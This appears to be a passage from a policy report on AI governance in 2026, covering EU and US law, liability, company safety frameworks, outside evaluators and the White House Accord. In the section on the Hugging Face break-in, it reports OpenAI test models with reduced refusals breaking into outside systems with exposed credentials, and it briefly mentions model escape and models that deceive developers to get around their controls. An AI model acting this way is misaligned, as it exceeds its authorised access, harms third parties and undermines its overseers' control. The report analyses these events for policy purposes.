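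The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used about half the computation that triggers the presumption of systemic risk, though the Commission can also designate smaller models. The exemption covers information that a modifier may badly need. In the hospital example, the modifier could have run its own tests on the published weights, but it couldn't have learned from them what the developer had already found.

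The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The higher figure applies, so the maximum fine is €15 million for any company with worldwide turnover below €500 million.

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk. The office has also opened a channel for downstream companies to report providers. This could help with the accountability horizon, because a modifier that can't get proper documentation can now report the provider.

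The office is small for the job. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). National regulators, who will handle most cases involving deployers, are less prepared. The Chinese news outlet Yicai reports that only eight member states had given the Commission their main contact point by March, although the deadline was August 2025. Rules for high-risk uses of AI, which contain many of the deployers' duties, won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

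### California, New York and Congress

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

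New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's law more closely, and it uses the same revenue threshold. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Both laws exclude hosts and deployers unless they train frontier models. They also exclude developers whose models are all below the compute threshold, a gap that is growing as algorithms improve. OpenAI is covered because of its largest models, but gpt-oss-120b was trained with only a twentieth of the computation needed to count as a frontier model under SB 53.

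The law is less clear about companies that modify existing models. In deciding who is a frontier developer, California counts the computation used in the original training run and in any later training that the developer applies to an existing model, but it doesn't clearly say whether a modifier has to include computation that another company used. A small company could become a frontier developer by lightly modifying a very large model if that computation counts, but hardly any modifiers are covered if it doesn't.

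| Organisation | EU AI Act | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Model duties, with more for systemic risk and fewer for some open-source models | Covered if it trains a large enough model; most duties also depend on revenue |
| Modifier | Model duties after a very large modification; product duties if it sells a product | Usually outside |
| Host | Few duties specific to hosting | Outside |
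| Deployer | Some disclosure duties now; more for high-risk uses from December 2027 | Outside |

Foreign developers can be covered too, but a state attorney general would struggle to collect a penalty from a Chinese company with no American assets.

Congress has considered overriding state AI laws but hasn't done so. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would also override state laws, but would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models.

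Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects states to keep different laws, though a federal standard is possible. Responsibility for harms that pass through several companies would depend largely on whether a federal duty of care also covered companies that modify or deploy a model. A duty that covered only developers would leave the same gap as the state laws, and if it also overrode those laws, no state could fill the gap.

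### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face should have been a relatively easy case, because OpenAI had trained the models and was running and testing them itself. Even so, the public learned the facts in stages, mostly from the companies involved.

Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) that an autonomous AI agent had got into part of the company's systems earlier that week. The agent had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that the agent had tampered with public models, but was still checking whether it had reached any customer or partner data. The company didn't know at that point whose agent it was.

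OpenAI (2026) revealed on 21 July that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that the company had never intended to release. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability and had deliberately reduced their tendency to refuse.

On 28 July, Axios reported in *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) that there was another victim, a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs, which had confirmed the break-in. Nolan (2026) points out in *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had named Modal in its latest account of the incident. Also on 28 July, OpenAI said its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four services during the incident, and a few more accounts during other tests.

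Responsibility for the Modal break-in is harder to divide. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told reporters that the customer had set up an interface that anyone on the internet could use, and that Modal's platform was not compromised. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the agent used the customer's account to launch attacks. The customer could have closed the interface and Modal could perhaps have warned about it, but neither controlled OpenAI's test. OpenAI still bears most of the responsibility on the criteria of contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm.

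Hugging Face investigated with its own staff and AI tools. OpenAI's security team had also noticed the unusual activity, and OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the models had done. It also asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI, to assess the models' behaviour. These outside investigators add credibility, but they were chosen by OpenAI, the company under investigation.

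OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and tightened its internal controls, accepting that this would slow its research. It began notifying the owners of the affected services, gave Hugging Face access to its programme for cyber defenders and helped with Hugging Face's own report. It later published the technical report it had promised. Fortune (2026) reported that executives elsewhere in the industry had been pressing OpenAI for more details.

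The incident also exposed gaps in the law. SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or bodily injury, and this incident apparently caused neither. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only in certain circumstances. The EU's powers to enforce its AI Act began twelve days after OpenAI's announcement, and the Act's duties for models mainly concern those that companies put on the European market. According to Yicai, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

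If the attacker had instead run an open-weight model on rented servers, Hugging Face would have had the same evidence of an AI agent, but no developer could have searched its own records and come forward. The best lead might have been the server provider's records.

### Control points after release

Once developers lose control of a published model, governments have to act through others. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, a September article for the legal publication Lawfare, argues that export controls can still help, but only if governments apply them at the right points. The same question applies to other kinds of control:

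| Control point | Whom it can affect | Who can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Websites that distribute weights | People looking for an easy download | Anyone who already has a copy or finds one elsewhere |
| Hosts and cloud providers | People who rent computing power | Anyone with their own servers or a less careful host |
| Chip exports | Companies that need many chips | Anyone who needs only a few |
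| Government procurement | Companies that want public contracts | Everyone else, including criminals |

Hosts and cloud providers are probably the most useful of these for large models, because they can watch for abuse and cut off customers. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that AI services adopt "know your customer" checks like those used by banks. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), a law and economics blog post from Truth on the Market, also argues that companies providing access to models are often in the best position to act.

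American law can reach many of these hosts even when the model is Chinese. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* lists Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks among the companies that can offer Chinese models. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, sees this as a problem for American technology policy because American infrastructure helps rival models spread. But American hosting helps safety, because a model on an American server is easier to monitor than the same model in a country with no rules. If the United States barred its hosts from offering Chinese models, some customers would move to foreign hosts.

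Monitoring by hosts reduces privacy because they have to look at what customers are doing. A hospital may have chosen an open-weight model because it didn't want an outside company to read its data. A reasonable compromise would be for hosts to keep basic records and check the identity of customers who rent a lot of computing power, but inspect content only when there are signs of abuse.

Chip controls are much better at slowing the development of new models than at stopping people from using existing ones. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, but one server with eight Nvidia H200 chips can run GLM-5.3. The model's 753 billion parameters take up about 753 gigabytes at one byte each, and the eight chips have 1,128 gigabytes of memory. A chip shortage would limit how many copies someone could run at once, but a single copy may be enough for an attack.

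Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points to a growing grey market and to developers who have learned to do more with fewer chips. It predicts that people will get around any single control, and recommends several layers, including limits on who can use advanced models. This makes sense as long as the layers fail for different reasons, but some can fail together, since someone with a smuggled server can avoid both chip controls and monitoring by hosts.

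Governments can control a closed model much more directly, though the result may be crude. Khawam writes that on 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers.

Such an order could not switch off a published model. American export rules generally exempt information that is already public, and nobody could carry out the order. Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that in July the Trump administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it. Being listed could make it harder for these companies to train their next models, but wouldn't affect copies of their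 current ones.

Uren adds that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions of its own, including on open-weight models. China could do far more than the United States to control Chinese models, because it can act before a developer publishes the weights.

Government procurement rules could help prevent accidents, though they do little against deliberate misuse because criminals don't bid for government contracts. A government could require suppliers to name the model a product is built on, pass on that model's test results and show that they had tested their own version. Cursor didn't name Kimi K2.5 as the underlying model when it launched Composer 2. Under such a requirement, public buyers would have known which model they were getting, and other customers might have asked for the same information.

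### Safe harbours and stricter liability

The laws described so far mostly tell companies what to test, publish or report. Victims seeking compensation generally have to rely on other laws, such as those on negligence and defective products. Contracts often make this harder. Cobbe and colleagues note that AI service providers disclaim responsibility for what happens through their services, and open-weight licences commonly do the same. These terms may stop a customer from suing, but they don't normally bind someone who never agreed to them, such as a patient in the hospital example.

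How courts divide damages also affects how careful companies are. Suppose the agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 million in harm at the hospital, an expected loss of $100,000, and the modifier could remove the danger for $40,000. If a court would split the damages equally among the four organisations, the modifier expects to pay $25,000 a year. Over one year, leaving the flaw alone saves the modifier $15,000, even though fixing it would prevent $100,000 in expected harm. If the modifier expected to pay for all the harm, it would fix the flaw.

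Under *joint and several liability*, a victim can claim the full amount from any one of the responsible companies, which then has to recover the others' shares. This protects victims when one company is bankrupt or out of reach, but it improves incentives only if the final shares reflect what each company could have prevented. With equal shares, the modifier would still end up paying only a quarter.

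Under *strict liability*, a company pays for certain harms even if it was careful. A review on the legal website Jotwell notes that the problem of many hands has already led to arguments for applying strict liability to algorithmic systems. The main advantage is that victims don't have to find out which of several companies was careless, often from records that only those companies hold.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim for injury, damage to property and loss of data without proving negligence, but they must show that the product was defective and caused the harm. Someone who substantially modifies a product can be liable as its manufacturer. The directive exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software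 into a commercial product can be liable for it.

That division makes sense for the hospital example, because the patients could claim from the modifier that sold the agent. It works less well when someone downloads a model and uses it to attack others. There may be no product seller between the developer and the victim, and the attacker may be impossible to find.

Making the developer pay for every such attack would be hard to reconcile with open release. A closed developer can charge customers more to cover expected claims and cut off those who cause them. An open-weight developer can do neither, because it doesn't charge users and can't see who they are. American developers with valuable assets would probably stop publishing weights, while Chinese developers, whom American courts can't easily reach, could continue.

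A duty of care is less demanding, because a developer is liable only if it failed to take reasonable precautions. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that banning open-weight models would be a terrible idea, but that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. For an open-weight developer, reasonable precautions might include measuring how dangerous the model is with its safeguards removed, and publishing known flaws. They couldn't reasonably include monitoring copies the developer can't see.

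The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, wants more American open-weight models. It proposes a *safe harbour*, a legal provision that would protect AI companies from antitrust liability under certain conditions, so that they could cooperate on security, including against distillation and model theft. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

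This safe harbour wouldn't stop victims from suing, so Congress could adopt it together with stricter liability. But a developer that expected large damages claims from open-weight models would be less willing to accept the bargain. If claims were too hard to bring, the public would get more open-weight models with little prospect of compensation when one caused harm.

The independent evaluation is the most valuable safety measure in the proposal, because it takes place while the developer can still withhold the model. A fixed schedule might pressure evaluators to approve a model on time, so they would need the power to delay its release without the developer losing its antitrust protection. The added risk of misuse would be fairly small if the companies released models no more capable than the Chinese ones already available. A newer American model could reduce accidents if it replaced a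 less reliable Chinese one.

A workable arrangement would add a duty of care to the evaluation. A developer that passed the evaluation would get some protection against claims over dangers it couldn't reasonably have found, but would lose it if it had hidden test results from the evaluator or from companies building on the model. Chinese developers would still be largely beyond the reach of lawsuits, so people harmed by a flaw in a Chinese model would usually have to seek compensation from the company that modified, hosted or used it.

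## Whether safety commitments hold when rivals can ignore them

AI companies have mostly kept the safety promises that demand little of them, such as publishing what their models can do. They have been much less reliable about the more demanding promise to hold a model back until it is safe, even if competitors carry on. Four leading developers have weakened that promise, and some cited competitors as the reason. Outside checks have improved since the summer of 2026, but most cover only American companies. A company that breaks a voluntary commitment still faces little more than bad publicity.

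### What companies promised

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect unreleased weights from theft and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to help people identify AI-generated content, report on their models' abilities and limits, study risks to society and use AI to help solve major problems.

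The July text covered only models more powerful than the industry's existing frontier. Read literally, it exempted a model that only matched the leader's, even though that model could be just as dangerous. The September text instead compared each new model with the same company's previous best.

Sixteen companies made a second set of promises at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds beyond which the company would consider a model's risk intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below them. Each company chose its own thresholds, but anyone could check whether it had published a framework by the deadline.

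| Frontier developer | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House Accord, 2026 | Published its own safety framework by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Z.AI (formerly Zhipu) | No | Yes | No | No |
| Alibaba | No | No | No | No |
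| DeepSeek | No | No | No | No |
| Moonshot AI | No | No | No | Not assessed |

Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot therefore signed none of the three. Alibaba and DeepSeek did sign a separate set of Chinese industry commitments in December 2024.

### How well they kept the promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They searched for what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 and gave the company a point for each test that this material showed it had met.

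The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Meta scored 67% and Apple, which had signed only months before, scored 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

A zero means that a company published no adequate evidence, not that it broke a promise. Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security in detail. Some high scores are equally hard to interpret. The average for labelling AI-generated content was 92%, partly because companies that don't make audio or image models passed automatically.

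The commitments were also vaguely worded. Two researchers scored every test separately and agreed 76% of the time before discussing their differences. Two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time, so even careful readers often couldn't tell whether a company had done what it promised. Wang and colleagues recommend commitments that are precise, publicly verifiable and suited to each company's place in the supply chain. They point out that the White House gave duties to secure model weights to some companies that mostly use other people's models.

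The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. All 16 companies passed the test for reporting what their models can do, but they would probably have advertised that without the commitments.

In the Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.AI and Alibaba received a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

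These grades are judgements about how safe a company's practices are, so they depend on the judges. The institute has long campaigned for stronger action on catastrophic AI risk, and several members of its panel share its concerns. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer its survey, which may have lowered their grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports Mistral's complaint that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add their own safety controls. This is a fair point about monitoring and filters, but an open-weight developer can still publish a safety framework and test a model before releasing it.

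The Future of Life Institute's index also shows that two companies that signed the Seoul promise, Z.AI and Mistral, had not published a framework 16 months after the deadline. Neither suffered any obvious consequence. Z.AI has since helped to write a risk-management framework for open-weight models. The other five frontier developers that signed did publish frameworks, but several updated them as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States, so it's hard to tell how much the pledge contributed.

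More worryingly, according to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges in their frameworks to pause unilaterally if a model approaches a danger threshold.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

Each of these four companies has published a framework under which a competitor's behaviour can change its own obligations:

| Developer and version | What a rival's behaviour can change | Conditions |
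|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | It must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Google may decide whether to adopt some recommended protections according to whether others adopt similar ones | No fixed test for when this applies |
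| Meta, February 2025 | A model is "critical" only if it uniquely makes a catastrophe possible, so a rival's equal model can keep it below the threshold | Meta doesn't have to announce an exception, because the comparison is part of the threshold |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Anthropic commits to delay a highly capable model only if it is clearly ahead, or if all relevant rivals have strong safety measures | If a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and an independent trust must approve |

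OpenAI's clause is the most demanding of the four on paper, because the company must tell the public if it loosens its safeguards and must still keep them stronger than its rival's. Its main weakness is that OpenAI judges whether it has met its own conditions. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule its internal safety advisers, and says it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without executives' agreement.

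Meta has updated its framework since February 2025. Its original definition shows how a company can build a comparison with rivals into a threshold without writing an exception.

Anthropic made the largest recent change in February 2026, when it rewrote its safety policy. The earlier version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks every developer should do, and says the company can't commit to the second by itself.

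The two lists differ most for the most dangerous models. If a model could replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic thinks its developer should be able to show that even a well-funded group couldn't misuse or steal it. Anthropic itself promises only that its protections will be at least as strong as those it already uses against less capable misuse, and that they will cover more kinds of request. It hasn't promised to stop if those protections turn out to be too weak.

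In two situations, it does promise to delay a highly capable model, meaning one that could replace its whole research staff or that brings a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration in progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
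- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

These situations leave a large gap between them. Anthropic has not committed to delay if it is roughly level with several competitors and one of them is careless, which is when a race is most dangerous. The policy says Anthropic would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but this leaves the decision to its managers at the time.

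The second commitment also gets harder to trigger as more companies reach the frontier. If each competitor independently has a 90% chance of being able to prove that it is careful, the chance that all of them can is 81% with two competitors and 43% with eight.

Critics disagree about how big a change this was, but the old policy was already partly conditional on what other developers did. The 2025 text allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act. The new policy brings that exception much closer to being the rule. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post, objects that the old policy was presented as unconditional and that making it conditional is a massive change. Anthropic also says that its old policy applied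 whatever other developers did. Both descriptions slightly overstate how unconditional the old policy was.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments, but credits it for saying so openly rather than quietly breaking them later. If Anthropic relies on the argument that its models add little to the danger others create, the new policy usefully requires it to explain what it knows about those competitors and still acknowledge when the total risk is high.

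Softer promises are harder to check, though. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy in 2024, it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It could identify this lapse because the policy set a three-month interval. Nobody can measure so precisely whether an argument for safety is "strong". Anthropic has also issued nine versions of the policy in under three years, five of them between February and July 2026. Some of the changes closed gaps, but a competitor deciding whether to rely on the policy has to allow for it changing again.

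### How two clauses can trigger each other

Suppose developers A and B each finish a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, and each needs three months to build proper protections. Both have promised to wait, unless a rival releases a comparable model without protections or is about to do so.

If each company is confident that the other will wait, both wait. But if A hears that B plans to release next week, A's clause allows it to go first. A's release then triggers B's clause, which allows B to release its model too, even if the rumour about B was false. Both companies have then followed their policies and still released unprotected models.

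OpenAI's conditions would prevent this version, because they require an actual release and some effort to confirm what happened. But even a rule that a company must stay more protective than its rival can fail if the companies misjudge each other. Suppose companies A and B both score 100 on a scale of protection, and each may lower its score to one point above its rival's. If both have accurate information, neither has a reason to change its protections.

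Now suppose each underestimates the other by 10%, because it knows about all its own safeguards but can't see some of its rival's. A thinks B is at 90, so it drops to 91. B now thinks A is at about 82 and drops to 83. A responds by dropping to about 76. After n moves, the company that has just moved is at

10 + 90 × 0.9^n

or about 41 after ten moves. The decline slows down as it approaches 10. Each time, the company that moves sincerely believes that it is still the more careful of the two.

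Real companies don't adjust their safeguards on a single scale, and they would probably notice if things got this bad. But they could plausibly underestimate their rivals' safeguards, since companies keep many security measures secret and tend to think well of themselves. If each company instead overestimated its rival's safeguards, neither would use its clause. Better information about competitors' safeguards could therefore prevent much of the damage from these clauses without anyone rewriting them.

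### The case against stopping alone

Anthropic defends its new policy as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen when it changed the policy.

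The strength of this defence depends on how a catastrophe would happen. Suppose a careful developer carries a 1% risk of catastrophe and a careless one carries 5%. If only the winner of the race could cause a catastrophe, and each is equally likely to win, the total risk is 3%, rising to 5% if the careful developer drops out. If either could cause one independently, the total risk is 5.95% while both continue and falls to 5% if the careful one stops.

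The defence is therefore strongest when developers are racing for a decisive advantage and weakest for accidents, such as a model escaping from a test. Another problem is that every developer can use it, and probably none thinks of itself as the careless one.

A developer acting alone can also do less than stop completely. It can keep its filters or improve its security and still stay near the frontier, although both cost money. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports a more expensive step. Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. This is evidence that a leading company can hold back to some extent without a guarantee that others will follow. It is too early to tell whether the pause would last if a competitor released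 a clearly better model. A pause on general release also doesn't by itself stop a company from using new models internally.

Many people inside the companies doubt that this kind of restraint can achieve much. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarises their argument. The companies believe they are close to automating AI research, and capabilities could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. Every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has yet built the tools to coordinate. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools.

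The signatories included Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. They were not asking for an immediate pause. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that many of those he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause but not an immediate one.

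They also disagreed about what to do next. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to design the arrangements voluntarily before the government stepped in.

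The statement suggests that a coordinated slowdown would have support inside several competing companies. In the example with A and B, each developer waits if it is confident that the other will, and public support from a rival's senior staff makes that confidence a little more reasonable. But employees can't commit their employers, and the prominent signatories all work for American-owned companies. The statement also isn't independent evidence that slowing down alone would fail, since that claim gives the companies a respectable reason to continue.

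Experts told Nolan that no company can credibly slow down alone, because outsiders need a way to verify that the slowdown is real and that everyone faces the same rules. OpenAI's experience that month shows why self-assessment isn't enough. Several outside experts thought the break-in at Hugging Face might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's framework, at which the company had pledged to pause development until it had better controls. OpenAI didn't confirm whether it had reached the threshold.

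### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators could settle some of these questions, because they see evidence that a company doesn't publish. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in October 2026, and OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates | Six METR staff, plus other evaluators with less access | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
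| Access | Similar to an employee's, for METR | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto METR's reports; other evaluators have more limited rights | The evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can ask them to delay |

METR's position at Anthropic looks stronger, because broad access makes it harder for a company to steer evaluators away from a problem. OpenAI's arrangement involves more organisations, so it depends less on one group's judgement. Redactions can still leave the public with little information, as happened with METR's assessment of how quickly Anthropic is improving its models.

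Anthropic's scaling policy adds a partial remedy. When Anthropic publishes a heavily redacted risk report on a highly capable model, at least one outside reviewer must see the full version, except for material that Anthropic has a legal reason to withhold. The reviewer then comments publicly on the reasoning and on whether the redactions are justified. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company, and Anthropic must avoid those who depend entirely on work from AI companies. Anthropic also shares the complete report with at least 200 employees, who could object if the public version were misleading.

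An evaluator can report that a company has broken its promise, but cannot stop the company from releasing a model. Customers, employees or governments then have to decide whether to act. The company can also end a voluntary arrangement with the evaluator, although doing so just before a critical report would look very bad.

METR's presence at both companies could help when one misjudges the other's safeguards. If OpenAI wrongly suspected that Anthropic had weakened its safeguards, METR might be able to confirm that it hadn't, without revealing how the safeguards work. Both companies would have to permit this, and METR would have to make the kind of direct comparison it has so far tried to avoid.

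These agreements cover two of the nine frontier developers. They give no information about the other seven, including all the leading Chinese ones, or about what customers do with an open-weight model.

Safety commitments may still influence companies that haven't signed them. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September, the White House Accord recommended outside evaluation later that month, and OpenAI's agreements followed in November. This sequence fits Amodei's account of a "race to the top", in which responsible practices spread between companies. It also fits a simpler explanation, that a summer of embarrassing security incidents may have made every company want outside support.

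### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

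1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including any tendency to break into other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company acts on them.

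This is more specific about who should check whom than the 2023 commitments were, and it covers training as well as release. But it leaves much of the content to the companies, which agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. An auditor can confirm that a company follows its own procedures even if those procedures are too weak.

The accord creates no new legal requirements and carries no penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. According to its text, it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

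Internal checks work only if the people in charge act on what they find. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord's board committee might have helped by giving safety staff someone above those executives to tell, though that would depend on whether the directors were willing to overrule a chief executive while the company was racing its rivals.

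xAI may be the accord's most valuable signatory, because the least careful developers affect total risk the most and the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. The accord doesn't bind Z.AI, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Mistral or the many companies that modify open-weight models.

### Washington's two interventions

The US government showed in mid-2026 that it could enforce restrictions when it wanted to, which was a sharp change of direction. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Trump told officials in January 2025 to end the previous administration's measures on advanced AI, and his July 2025 action plan described a race for global dominance.

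The first intervention was the June export-control order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Nolan, access returned after several weeks. The second came after officials decided that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had abilities similar to those that had prompted the first. OpenAI had to delay the full release and divide access into restricted tiers.

The government acted against both companies, which reduced the advantage OpenAI would otherwise have gained from Anthropic's suspension. A voluntary commitment can't do this, because a company that keeps its commitment can't force its rivals to do the same. The government still treated the two companies unequally, since Anthropic's customers lost all access to the models while some of OpenAI's could use GPT-5.6.

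Nolan describes the government's approach as restricting models and selectively releasing them, with few rules and little transparency. This makes it hard for companies to plan. A company that knows which abilities will lead to restrictions can build protections in advance and expect its competitors to be treated the same way. If officials decide case by case, the company may put more effort into lobbying them, and it may have a reason to reveal less about what its models can do.

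Restrictions on release also don't cover models that a company uses only internally, such as the prototype in the Hugging Face break-in. The US government couldn't stop Chinese developers from publishing their models either. Z.AI released the weights of GLM-5.2 in June, the same month Anthropic had to switch off its two models.

### The hotline with China

In September, during a Chinese state visit, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents. It is the only recent arrangement that might include Chinese developers. The hotline connects governments rather than companies, so it depends on each government finding out what its own developers have done.

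A hotline is most useful after something has gone wrong. If an American company's model escaped and attacked Chinese networks, Washington could explain that it was an accident before Beijing treated it as deliberate. That could prevent escalation, and regular contact might make later agreements easier. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they first agreed to limit their nuclear missiles.

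It does much less to keep safety commitments in place, because neither government has a strong reason to report an incident that reveals a secret project or a weakness in its security. A Chinese developer that wanted to hide a problem would at first need to hide it only from its own government. And if someone in a third country causes an incident with a downloaded open-weight model, perhaps no developer in either country will know about it.

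## Whether merging projects would reduce racing and improve security

Merging America's leading AI projects would probably reduce racing between American companies, but it could intensify the race with China. Thieves would also have fewer projects to target, but the merged project would be more valuable to steal from. The safety benefits are therefore less certain than supporters of having few developers tend to assume, and they depend heavily on who runs the merged project.

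The most detailed public analysis is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar. They define centralising as merging all Western AGI projects or shutting down all but the leading one. In practice, they treat "Western" as American.

### Racing at home and abroad

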